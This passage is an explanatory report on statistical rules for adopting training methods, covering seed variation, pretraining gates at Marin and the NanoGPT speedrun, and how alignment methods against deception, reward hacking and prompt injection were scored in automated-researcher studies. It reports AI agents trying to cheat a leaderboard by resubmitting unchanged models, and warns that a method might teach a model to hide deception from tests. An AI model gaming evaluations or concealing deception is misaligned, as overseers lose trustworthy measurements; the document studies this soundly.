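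These figures assume that the new method does not reduce capability. If it truly reduces it by half a point, it is only half a point from the margin, and the required number of items quadruples to about 24,700. Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests and reports 80% power, but an equivalence test must rule out differences beyond the margin in both directions, which reduces the power to about 60%. An equivalence test in the paired example would need about 8,600 items to reach 80% power.

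### More items do not remove seed variation

These calculations compare two trained models, but the team is choosing between the methods used to train them. If the team retrained both models with new seeds, their scores would change, no matter how many questions the test included.

Suppose that capability scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds and the team trains three models with each method. Even with unlimited test items, the standard error of the difference is

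√(1²/3 + 1²/3) ≈ 0.8 points

A standard error of 0.8 points is too large for a one-point margin. The upper end of the interval lies 1.645 × 0.8, or about 1.3 points, above the measured loss. A method that causes no real loss would pass only if it scored about a third of a point better than the baseline by chance, which happens about one time in three. For 80% power the team needs 13 seeds per method, and more once it accounts for the limited number of items.

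Scores can vary widely between training seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the researchers dropped five conclusions they had already written down. The largest gain they had seen in a single comparison was 6.3 points. They calculated that detecting a gain of that size with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method, which was beyond their budget.

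Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much results vary between seeds. In that study, the 95% interval for this variation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. But other measures hardly changed across the same seeds, with all three models reasoning in Greek and at about the same length. The deception team should therefore measure seed variation separately for deception and capability.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found variation similar to that in the Greek result. It fine-tuned models on standard language tasks with five seeds each, and the standard deviation on the least stable task was about four points. When repeated training runs are too expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring the variation among the last few saved versions of a single run instead. This is much better than ignoring the variation, but it would probably miss the occasional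 run that goes badly wrong from the start, as one of the three Greek runs may have done.

### Several measures, many candidates and early looks

The deception rule requires the method to pass on both of its measures. Requiring every measure to pass doesn't make false adoption more likely, so it needs no statistical correction, but it does make false rejection more likely. If a good method has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both. With ten such tests, the chance of passing all of them is 11%. A team that requires a method to pass many tests therefore needs more statistical power on each one.

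The alternative is a weighted score, such as the fall in deception minus four times the loss in capability. This needs only one test, and the team has to state how much capability it would give up for a given fall in deception. But a large gain can offset a loss that the team meant to rule out. A method that eliminated deception, a fall of 12 points, but lowered capability by two points would score the same as one that cut deception by four points without lowering capability. It is usually better to set firm limits on harms and use a weighted score only to rank the methods that stay within them.

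The team may also want to record outcomes the experiment is too small to test properly, such as whether the model flatters users more. *Preregistration and Transparency* recommends labelling these as secondary in advance, since a non-significant result on one has no clear meaning.

The simplest correction for testing many candidates is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates. With twenty methods, each would have to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. The deception test would then need about 1,670 cases per model, less than twice the original 880. A team that reruns only the winner, with new seeds and new test cases, can use the ordinary 5% level in that second round.

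Looking at the results early causes a similar problem. Suppose the team evaluates its cases in five equal batches, tests for significance after each and stops at the first significant result. With a 5% level each time, a useless method would show a significant difference about 14% of the time. Using a level of about 1.6% at each look brings the total back to 5%. The team doesn't need this correction if it looks early only to abandon failing methods, because stopping for failure can't cause it to adopt a useless method. It could still drop a useful one, so it should stop early only if the results are very poor.

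### Kill criteria and negative controls

A kill criterion sets in advance how poor a result must be for a method to be dropped. *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers*, a blog post by a compression researcher, argues for writing kill criteria separately from the conditions for success, because people midway through a long experiment are tempted to wait and see. In one of the researcher's projects, an idea that looked marginal on four layers of a model did far worse on sixteen. It met the kill criterion, and the researcher dropped it.

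The post's sample criterion is too strict for noisy measurements. It would end the work if the method did worse than the baseline in any one of 12 combinations of layer and parameter type. If a method truly improved all 12 by one standard error each, and the errors were independent, at least one would still come out worse by chance 87% of the time. A kill criterion should be a result that noise is very unlikely to produce. For example, the deception team might stop if each of the first three seeds loses more than five points of capability.

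A negative control is a condition that should show no effect. The deception team could fine-tune some models on the same number of examples, with the same settings, but use examples unrelated to honesty. If deception falls by four points in these models too, any fine-tuning of that length may have the same effect, and the team has no evidence for its method in particular. The team could also compare two sets of baseline models trained with different seeds, which should show no difference.

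Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared two training methods with random controls. They first selected training examples by how well structured the reasoning was, and registered a prediction that this would beat random selection by more than two points. The advantage was half a point. They later trained one model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers, and gave another model random rewards. With real rewards, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%. The model with random rewards did not improve, so extra training alone could not explain the change.

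Controls can also reveal broken measurements. In the same project, the researchers remeasured their starting model and found that only 1.1% of its answers lacked the final line, down from 24% earlier. A default setting had switched off the model's reasoning. Nothing had crashed, and without the repeated measurement they might have credited the new training with the change. Singh found an even larger effect: using a different program to extract answers raised one model's accuracy from 23% to 57% on identical output. When a control gives the wrong result, the team should declare the experiment void and repair it, because the result isn't evidence for or against the method.

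### What the two errors cost

The 5% level is a convention, and changing it exchanges one kind of error for the other. With 880 cases per model, and leaving seed variation aside, the deception team could choose any of these:

| Two-sided significance level | Chance of adopting a useless method | Chance of rejecting a method that cuts deception by four points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 50% |
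| 5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |

Which row is best depends on what each error costs and how many candidate methods work. Let q be the probability that the method works, A the cost of a false adoption and R the cost of a false rejection. If a and b are the error rates in the second and third columns, then

expected cost = (1 − q) × a × A + q × b × R

If a method has an even chance of working, the 5% significance level minimises the expected harm from wrong decisions when a false adoption is about five times as bad as a false rejection. If only one method in five works, 5% is the best level when the two errors are about equally bad. A team that uses 5% out of habit is therefore making an unnoticed assumption about how bad each error is.

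Researchers choose very different significance levels. *Preregistration and Transparency* works through a case with a fixed amount of data and a decision that can't wait. In that case, raising the significance level from 5% to 15% lowers the sum of the false positive and false negative rates from 41% to 29%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends 0.5% for new claims about how AI affects the people who use it, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Both can be right, because other researchers may build on a published claim for years, whereas a team that must train a model next month has to use one method or the other.

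For a safety method that takes little computing and has no side effects, a false adoption mostly wastes computing until somebody tests the method again, while a false rejection leaves users with a model that deceives them in 12% of cases when it could have been 8%. A significance level of 15% or 20% seems reasonable there. The team should ask for much stronger evidence if the company would relax its other precautions because of the result, or if the method might teach the model to hide deception from the test, because a false adoption could then leave a model in use that is more dangerous than its developers believe. The team has to choose the level before it sees the results, since otherwise it can pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

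### The finished rule

The deception team keeps the 5% level because its managers plan to do less manual review of the model if the method works. To allow for seed variation of one point on each measure, the team uses 20 seeds per method and increases the deception test from 880 to 1,000 cases and the capability test from 6,200 to 20,000 paired items. Both tests then have slightly more than 80% power.

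| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Adopt | The 95% interval for the fall in deception lies wholly above zero, and the 90% interval for the loss of capability lies wholly below one point |
| Drop | The deception interval lies wholly below four points, or the capability interval lies wholly above one point; this takes precedence over "adopt" |
| Retest | Any other result: repeat once with 20 new seeds per method and new test items, analyse the new data alone, and keep the baseline if the result is again inconclusive |
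| Kill | Each of the first three seeds loses more than five points of capability |
| Void | Fine-tuning on unrelated examples also passes the deception test, or two sets of baseline models differ significantly |

The "drop" condition takes precedence because an effect can be statistically significant and still too small to be worth having. The retest gives a bad method a second chance to pass, which can double the risk of a false adoption. Over both rounds, the team would have at most a 5% chance of adopting a method with no effect on deception, and at most a 10% chance of adopting one that lowers capability by exactly one point. If the errors on the two measures are independent, the chance of adopting a harmless method that cuts deception by four points would be about 68% in the first round and 88% overall.

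A team may be able to afford forty fine-tuning runs but can rarely afford forty pretraining runs. With five seeds per method and 6,200 capability items, it could still have about 80% power on capability if it widened the margin to two points. It would have to widen the margin before seeing any results and accept a possible capability loss twice as large.

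## How do open pretraining projects decide which changes to keep?

A pretraining run for a large model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so developers can't repeat it dozens of times to test each change. They try changes on small models and short runs first, and a change must pass a test before each stage that needs more compute. This saves a lot of compute, but a method that does better than the alternatives in a small run may do worse in a large one. Open pretraining projects publish their code and experiments along with their models, so outsiders can check how well such tests work.

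### From validation loss to effective speed-up

Early decisions mostly depend on validation loss, a model's loss on text it didn't train on. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An average loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in 27. Developers see this loss after every run, so the validation text influences their choices even though the model doesn't train on it.

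Small models are too weak for most benchmarks to distinguish between them. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one model in the Delphi series, benchmark accuracy stays near chance for models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even while the probabilities they assign to answers improve smoothly.

Loss per token has a drawback of its own. Two models may split the same text into tokens of different lengths, and then their losses aren't comparable. Researchers therefore often convert the loss to bits per byte:

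bits per byte = total loss over the text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

If a token averages 4.5 bytes, a loss of 3.28 per token is 3.28 / (0.693 × 4.5), or about 1.05 bits per byte.

Neither unit tells a team what an improvement is worth. Effective speed-up does, because it states how much more compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss. To calculate it, a team needs a curve that relates loss to compute. A Marin contributor, ClassicLarry, in *Update moe/README.md and agent.md*, published this one for the project's mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token:

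loss(C) = 1.6 + 95.18 × C^(−0.0941)

C is the number of operations, and 1.6 is a floor that the team assumed no amount of compute would get below. If the new method's curve has the same floor and exponent, then

speed-up in compute = ((baseline loss − 1.6) / (new loss − 1.6))^(1/0.0941)

Suppose the baseline reaches a loss of 3.43 and the new method reaches 3.40 with the same compute. The speed-up is (1.83 / 1.80)^10.6, or about 1.19, so reducing the loss by less than 1% is equivalent to using 19% more compute. If the new method also processes 10% fewer tokens per second, the speed-up in actual time is 1.19 × 0.9, or about 1.07.

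### Twelve configurations, from two minutes to twelve hours

*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* provides an unusually complete record of a staged test of twelve configurations, which differed in depth, width, learning rate and batch size. One, called the bridge, had performed best in an earlier study and served as the reference. The researcher first checked the equipment with two-minute runs of three configurations, then screened all twelve on two machines with different graphics processors (GPUs). Only the best nine went on to the second ten-minute test.

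The table follows five configurations through the stages, ranked by their average bits per byte.

| Configuration | Parameters | 5 minutes (of 12) | 10 minutes, two seeds (of 9) | 60 minutes (of 4) | 12 hours (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 50 million | 9th | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| Greedy | 40 million | 10th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Narrow | 33 million | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| Six layers, lower learning rate | 26 million | 6th | 2nd | 4th | Not run |
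| Six layers, higher learning rate | 26 million | 2nd | 3rd | Not run | Not run |

A rule that kept the better half after five minutes would have dropped both the eventual winner and the runner-up. Some of this instability came from the machines. At five minutes, the rank correlation between machines was only 0.18 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

Model size probably explains more of it, because a small model processes more text in a fixed time and so gets ahead early. In the two-minute check, a model with 11.5 million parameters had processed four times as much text as the bridge and led it by 1.27 to 1.57 bits per byte. Over twelve hours, the larger model made better use of the text it processed. More seeds would not correct this bias, because short runs would favour small models every time. The researcher cautions that each stage used different seeds, so the changes in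 rank can't be attributed to running time alone.

The bridge stayed in because the plan reserved places for the reference and the greedy configuration, however they ranked in the short runs. The narrow configuration qualified with the best ten-minute score. Of the finalists, the greedy configuration failed the frozen 0.010 rule because its worst gap from the bridge was 0.023 bits per byte. The narrow configuration, as a cheaper alternative, had to stay within 0.020 on average, but its gap averaged 0.033. It would have failed even at 0.030, so its rejection depends much less on where the researcher set the threshold.

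The whole study used 169.2 GPU-hours, of which the twelve-hour runs took 144. The last stage alone would have taken 576 GPU-hours if all twelve configurations had been run through it. But the researcher never ran the skipped candidates for longer, and admits that one of them might have won. The researcher partly defends skipping them on the grounds that they all did worse at ten minutes than the narrow configuration, which later failed. This is a weak argument, because the bridge also did worse than the narrow configuration at ten minutes and then beat it.

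The most doubtful omission is the six-layer configuration with the higher learning rate, which was very slightly ahead of the bridge at that gate. A nearly identical configuration finished last at sixty minutes, which is some evidence that the omission did no harm. A team that uses gates regularly could get better evidence by occasionally running a randomly chosen rejected candidate to the end. After enough of these runs, it could estimate how often its gates reject a candidate that would have won.

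### Marin's public experiments and numerical gates

Marin tracks most of its experiments in public GitHub issues. An issue contains the question and links to the training runs, and the team adds a conclusion afterwards. Marin says its records cover every step, including failed experiments. Besides the data changes that brought no major improvement, its list of selected reports includes other rejected changes. The team judged one method for carrying settings from small models to large ones "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". Training with less precise numbers ran much faster but might take longer to reach a given loss.

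Some decisions to adopt a change are just as informal. For z-loss, a small penalty that keeps a model's raw output scores from growing too large, Marin concluded, "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." This is a non-inferiority claim without a margin, so a reader can't tell what result would have counted as harmful. The decision may still have been sensible, since z-loss adds little overhead and, in another experiment on the list, it helped with exploding output scores late in training.

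In spring 2026 Marin had stricter criteria for its mixture-of-experts recipe. ClassicLarry's revision of the project's instructions sets two gates:

| Gate | Training runs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 × 10¹⁷ and 1.70 × 10¹⁸ operations | Effective speed-up above 1 at both sizes |
| 2 | 9.00 × 10¹⁸ and 2.83 × 10¹⁹ operations | Effective speed-up above 1 at all four sizes, and a curve fitted to the four results must project a lower loss than the baseline's at 10²¹ and 10²³ operations |

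The baseline runs for the first gate took 0.6 and 2.8 hours, so testing a bad idea takes little time. Passing both gates is "typically" enough for adoption, but the team may still reject a change that, for example, uses too much memory. It may also accept a change that makes training more stable without lowering the loss at small scale.

An AI agent can run both gates without asking for confirmation. The instructions require it to open a public issue for each experiment and include the exact prompt that started it. Outsiders can therefore count how many candidates the agents tested.

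The gates' main weakness is that they include no margin for seed variation. Any speed-up above 1 counts, and the baseline table has one run per size. A change with no effect would beat the baseline in all four comparisons by chance about one time in sixteen, and some of those changes would also pass the projections. All candidates are compared with the same baseline runs, so one unlucky baseline run makes every candidate at that size look better.

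The published formula adds a smaller error by taking the baseline's compute from the fitted curve instead of from the actual run. A method identical to the baseline should score 1, but with the published results the formula gives 1.06 at the smallest size, 0.99 at the next and 1.04 at the third. Comparing the baseline with itself as a negative control exposes this error. The team could then correct the formula and set the threshold high enough to cover seed variation.

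### What the forecast of 2.252 shows

Marin registered a forecast for its run of 10²³ operations: an average loss of 2.252 on Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources. Candidates must beat the same number in the second gate. The forecast comes from the curve above, which the team fitted to runs of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so it was for a run with more than 300 times as many operations as the largest of them. At 10²¹ operations, the curve predicted a loss of 2.606, and the team measured 2.599. According to Liang, the run that later beat the forecast trained a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token.

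This success makes the second gate more credible. If the baseline's own curve had failed at 10²³ operations, there would be little reason to trust a candidate's projected loss at that scale. But beating a forecast isn't in itself evidence of a better recipe. The curve may have been too pessimistic, as it was at 10²¹, and the team had no competing run of the same size for comparison.

A forecast can also be very accurate by ordinary standards but too rough for choosing between methods. The error at 10²¹ operations was 0.007, or about 0.3% of the loss. On Marin's curve, that difference corresponds to about 8% of the compute, which is more than many useful changes save. A candidate's projection is even less certain because it depends on four small runs, the largest of which uses about 1/3,500 of the target's compute. If each of the four losses varied by 0.005 between seeds, the projected speed-up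 at 10²³ operations would have a standard error of about 9%.

The difference between two projections can be more reliable than either projection alone, because some errors affect both curves equally and cancel out. A team could check this by forecasting the results of two recipes and then training both with an intermediate amount of compute, such as 10²¹ operations. If the gap between the results matched the forecast, that would be direct evidence for the choice of recipe.

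### When small runs miss a failure

A loss curve can't capture every risk, as Marin found with an earlier model. The team planned its 32-billion-parameter model without QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier words to attend to. An 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial model had both trained stably without it. But the 32-billion-parameter run had frequent loss spikes, and after 80,000 steps and about 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer control them.

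According to its retrospective, the Marin team tried to stop loss spikes by limiting the size of updates, skipping suspicious ones, rebuilding the optimiser's internal records and switching to Muon. None of these worked, so the team finally added QK-Norm to the partly trained model. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes stopped. A small test of QK-Norm that compared only final losses could easily have shown no benefit, because the problem appeared late and only in some models. This is a good reason for Marin's newer criteria to allow stability improvements that don't lower the loss.

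The team made these decisions during the run. Marin explains that the team began its earlier 8-billion-parameter model without fully knowing the best recipe, and planned to change course as evidence arrived. That flexibility saved the larger model, but it makes individual changes harder to judge. In the last phase, the team replaced both the data shuffling method and the mathematics texts. The average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 65.2, but that comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. A team could stay flexible and still register its responses in advance, for instance by specifying how many loss spikes would lead it to add QK-Norm.

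### The NanoGPT speedrun

Marin's developers can override their gates, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun uses a much simpler rule that anyone can try to satisfy. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan explains that contributors compete to find the fastest way to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. Each record becomes the time the next contributor has to beat.

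The rules of *modded nanogpt*, in a copy from early 2025, forbid changes to the stream of training or validation text. They also require enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28, so a contributor can't claim a record from one lucky seed. If a contributor's runs average 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.0015, five runs give a p-value of about 0.04, which is too high, but ten give about 0.006 and meet the requirement.

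In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records set by 36 contributors since May 2024. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR found that most of the speed-up came from fairly simple changes, such as adopting a newly released software library. The changes METR classed as shallow or moderate together made training about 21 times as fast.

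Contributors publish almost none of their failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one, that three students reached after dozens of failed experiments. The significance test applies to each submission separately, so it doesn't correct for the number of variants tried. If a contributor tried fifty variants that all had a true average loss of exactly 3.28, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. This problem is limited because the next contributor has to reach the target again with fresh runs, and a record that depended on luck will be hard to build on.

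Other contests have added protections. In a separate track of the speedrun, contributors try to reach the target in the fewest steps by changing only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect, a company that has run AI agents on this track, reports that results must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking", or trying seeds until one gives a good result. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest for small models, the rules in *Record submissions* require a new record to improve the loss by at least 0.005 and reach p < 0.01.

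Errors can remain in the shared code even when a project has a public rule and full logs. METR reports that an AI system called Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring the attention window size setting for months. Any differences people measured while tuning that setting during those months were noise.

### Do gains at 124 million parameters transfer?

The main speedrun began with a 124-million-parameter model, about a thousandth the size of Marin's largest. The optimiser Muon is the best evidence that a gain found there can matter elsewhere. It first appeared in the speedrun's third record, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. Their use of Muon shows that it works at scale, but not that it keeps the same advantage. Wen, Qiu and their colleagues dispute that it does in their optimiser comparisons.

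People remember Muon because it spread, so it is a selected example too. A list of successful transfers doesn't show how many other records failed to transfer. METR cites 2025 work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A short contest at one model size can't identify such innovations, and may reject a method that only starts to help in larger models. The essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* makes the same criticism, and adds that contributors exploit features of the benchmark.

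Which changes a project keeps also depends on which resource it limits. The speedrun gives contributors plenty of text but very little time. *NanoGPT Slowrun* limits them to 100 million tokens but not in compute, and the lowest loss wins. Its organisers argue that large, heavily regularised models (trained with strong measures against memorising the data) and compute-heavy optimisers then become worthwhile. A developer running out of good text may learn more from the Slowrun, though its models are also far from full scale.

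A speedrun record is a good reason for a team choosing a pretraining method to put the change through the first gate, where it must beat the team's own baseline at more than one model size. Researchers could estimate how often such records transfer by testing a random sample of the 77 records at several larger sizes, with the success criteria fixed beforehand.

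## By what criteria have alignment training methods been judged?

Alignment researchers have no common unit for measuring improvement, whereas pretraining teams can express most improvements as compute saved. To judge a method that makes a model less deceptive, alignment researchers must choose tests of deception, combine the scores and decide how much capability they would give up. Published studies make these choices very differently, and few set a pass mark before the results came in.

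### How Anthropic's automated researchers scored their methods

The most detailed scoring system comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent and test alignment methods. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, designed a method and used it to train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model and added the result to a shared leaderboard.

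Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results, and the system then froze the paper. This is partial pre-registration because it fixes the agent's account of the method but contains no decision rule.

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks. The score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, which the researchers call safety headroom closed:

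headroom closed = (new score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

A perfect score is 1, and the baseline is the model before this training. If a model answers honestly in 60% of cases and a method raises this to 90%, the method closes 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, of the headroom. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over all the benchmarks for that failure. A method that closes 75%, 50% and 20% on three benchmarks scores

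(0.75 × 0.50 × 0.20)^(1/3) ≈ 42%

The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of headroom a method closes on three benchmarks. The weakest result therefore counts heavily, and a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the other two. The best method against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies only about 8% on the third.

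Changes of very different sizes can close the same share of headroom. Raising honest answers from 20% to 60% closes half the headroom, and so does raising them from 80% to 90%. The deception team in the earlier examples has a baseline that deceives in 12% of cases, so the four-point fall it wants would close a third of the headroom.

These were the best results for the ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Headroom closed |
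|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in a disguise | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
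| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

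Each figure is the best of many noisy scores, so it is probably somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmarks had about 200 test items on average. At a score of 90%, that gives a standard error of about two points, or five points of headroom in the example above. The researchers found 39 attempts at cheating. In 26 of them, an agent tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score. None of these became a reported result.

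The researchers set no minimum improvement. The highest-scoring method that passed the capability check won, whether it closed 96% or 26% of the headroom.

### A capability check that catches only large losses

A method failed if it significantly lowered the model's score on any of three capability benchmarks: 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. A drop counted as significant if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

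This condition applied from the start of the search, but it is lenient. Two intervals of equal width separate only when the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors, so a method fails only if there is evidence of harm at roughly the 0.6% level. Chen and colleagues explain that, with these sample sizes, a method passes unless it loses about 11 to 13 points.

IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one against deception. The best method against reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K. None of these losses was large enough to fail the check. All ten IFEval scores would be unlikely to fall if the methods were harmless, although methods tested on the same model share a baseline measurement. The paper's abstract says that the methods preserve general capability. On the web, Chen and colleagues instead write "largely preserving",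 which fits the results better.

If each benchmark had had a non-inferiority margin of five points, at least half of the ten winners would have failed. Testing that margin needn't have taken much more work. If the trained and untrained models disagreed on 20% of prompts, about 500 paired IFEval prompts would have given a method that does no harm an 80% chance of passing.

### The benchmark the agents never saw

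Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the researchers stored under a separate user account so that the agents couldn't read it. It had to test the same behaviour in a different setting. For deception, the agents optimised against scenarios from the MASK benchmark, and the held-out test was DeceptionBench, which gives models other incentives to deceive. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

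A method can do well on one held-out benchmark and still fail on similar ones. In a side experiment, agents optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one, but 2% and −12% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. A team whose rule relied only on the held-out benchmark would have adopted a method that worked against some of these attacks and not others.

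Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to study further. This meant the held-out benchmark was no longer an untouched test, so they used Petri for the final test. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

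The size of the improvement varied widely. The best prompt-injection method lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect score of 1. The best deception method lowered it from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. A team that set its threshold on the benchmarks alone could have greatly overestimated how honest the model had become.

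For deception, a method near the middle of the leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. One near the bottom, with a benchmark score just above zero, made the model worse than no training at all, at 8.1. Accepting any method that improved the benchmark score would therefore have been a bad criterion. Because the middle method matched the winner in the audit, a team could also have set a minimum audit score and chosen, from the methods that reached it, the one that lost the least capability. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere.

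### The comparison with 28 human researchers

The study also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The researchers implemented every proposal, trained it with three seeds and scored it in the same way. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

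For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, after more than a hundred attempts in each, while the human figure averages all six proposals, good and bad. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human proposal, the agents' method is only 20% ahead.

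The people who wrote proposals also never saw a score. An agent could learn that an attempt had damaged instruction following and fix the problem in the next round, whereas a human proposal that failed the capability check scored zero. Chen and colleagues therefore say they don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

Repeated testing probably explains much of the agents' lead. The best human and agent methods against deception shared the core idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. The researchers started 30 runs from human proposals and 30 without them, and the two groups scored similarly. The agents' lead is therefore good evidence that cheap, rapid testing finds better methods, but it does little to show that the agents have better ideas.

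### A gate that changed the winner

In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Each method's score, based on Petri's measurements, was the share of the ten kinds that improved multiplied by the geometric mean of the fraction of possible improvement achieved on those kinds. A method that improved only one could therefore score at most 10 out of 100.

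The easiest way to do well in such an audit is to refuse more requests, so the researchers set a limit on unjustified refusals before the search began. A judge rated each conversation from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10 (refusal of a plainly harmless request). The untrained model averaged 1.011, and a method failed if the whole 95% interval for its average was above 1.024.

The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 but failed because its refusal average of 1.871 broke the limit. It did better than the winner, which scored 21.61, on nine of the ten dimensions. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 broke the refusal limit.

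This is the clearest case among these studies of a condition, fixed in advance, that determined which method won, but it doesn't prove that the condition was a good one. An average of 1.871 on a ten-point scale may be acceptable in exchange for a much safer model, and the limit didn't allow for that tradeoff. The condition also had the same weakness as the capability check. The winner's own average was 1.047, above the limit, and it passed only because its interval reached down to 1.024. With more test conversations and the same average, the interval would have been narrower and the winner would have failed.

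### The test on a production model

Finally, Chen and colleagues asked whether a weaker AI system could align a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened any of the ten failures, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

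The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72%.

The seven-point difference is small given how little data Sonnet 5 used. But Sonnet 5 searched against the same audit that produced the 65%, so that figure is probably a little too high. Anthropic's full training also had to address problems outside these ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a serious omission for a method meant for production models.

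### Three studies of training on documents about AI

The automated researchers mostly used fine-tuning. Other methods act earlier, by adding documents about how AI systems behave to the text a model learns from. Three 2026 studies tested versions of this idea and reached different conclusions, largely because they used different tests.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI system faces a temptation and behaves well. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers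 had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models received the same fine-tuning and were prompted to be helpful and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

Tice and colleagues report that the method lowers the average score on seven benchmarks by at most four points, which they call minimal. That average includes losses of 11 points on two of the benchmarks, a science test and a test of physical common sense. The four-point figure is the difference between rounded averages of 49% and 45%, but the seven individual scores imply a loss of about 4.6 points. A team with a limit of four points could have accepted or rejected the method depending on which figures it used.

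Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers trained only one model per condition. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the loss came from the method and how much from the random seed, and the true loss could be larger than the "at most four points" they measured. They concluded that the loss was no obvious reason to forgo the method, but they had already seen the results when they made that judgement. When they added the documents only near the end of training, the loss was about two points and the model behaved nearly as well. A team could reasonably prefer that version, but the study didn't set a maximum acceptable loss or specify how much loss a given improvement in behaviour would justify, so its results can't settle which version is better.

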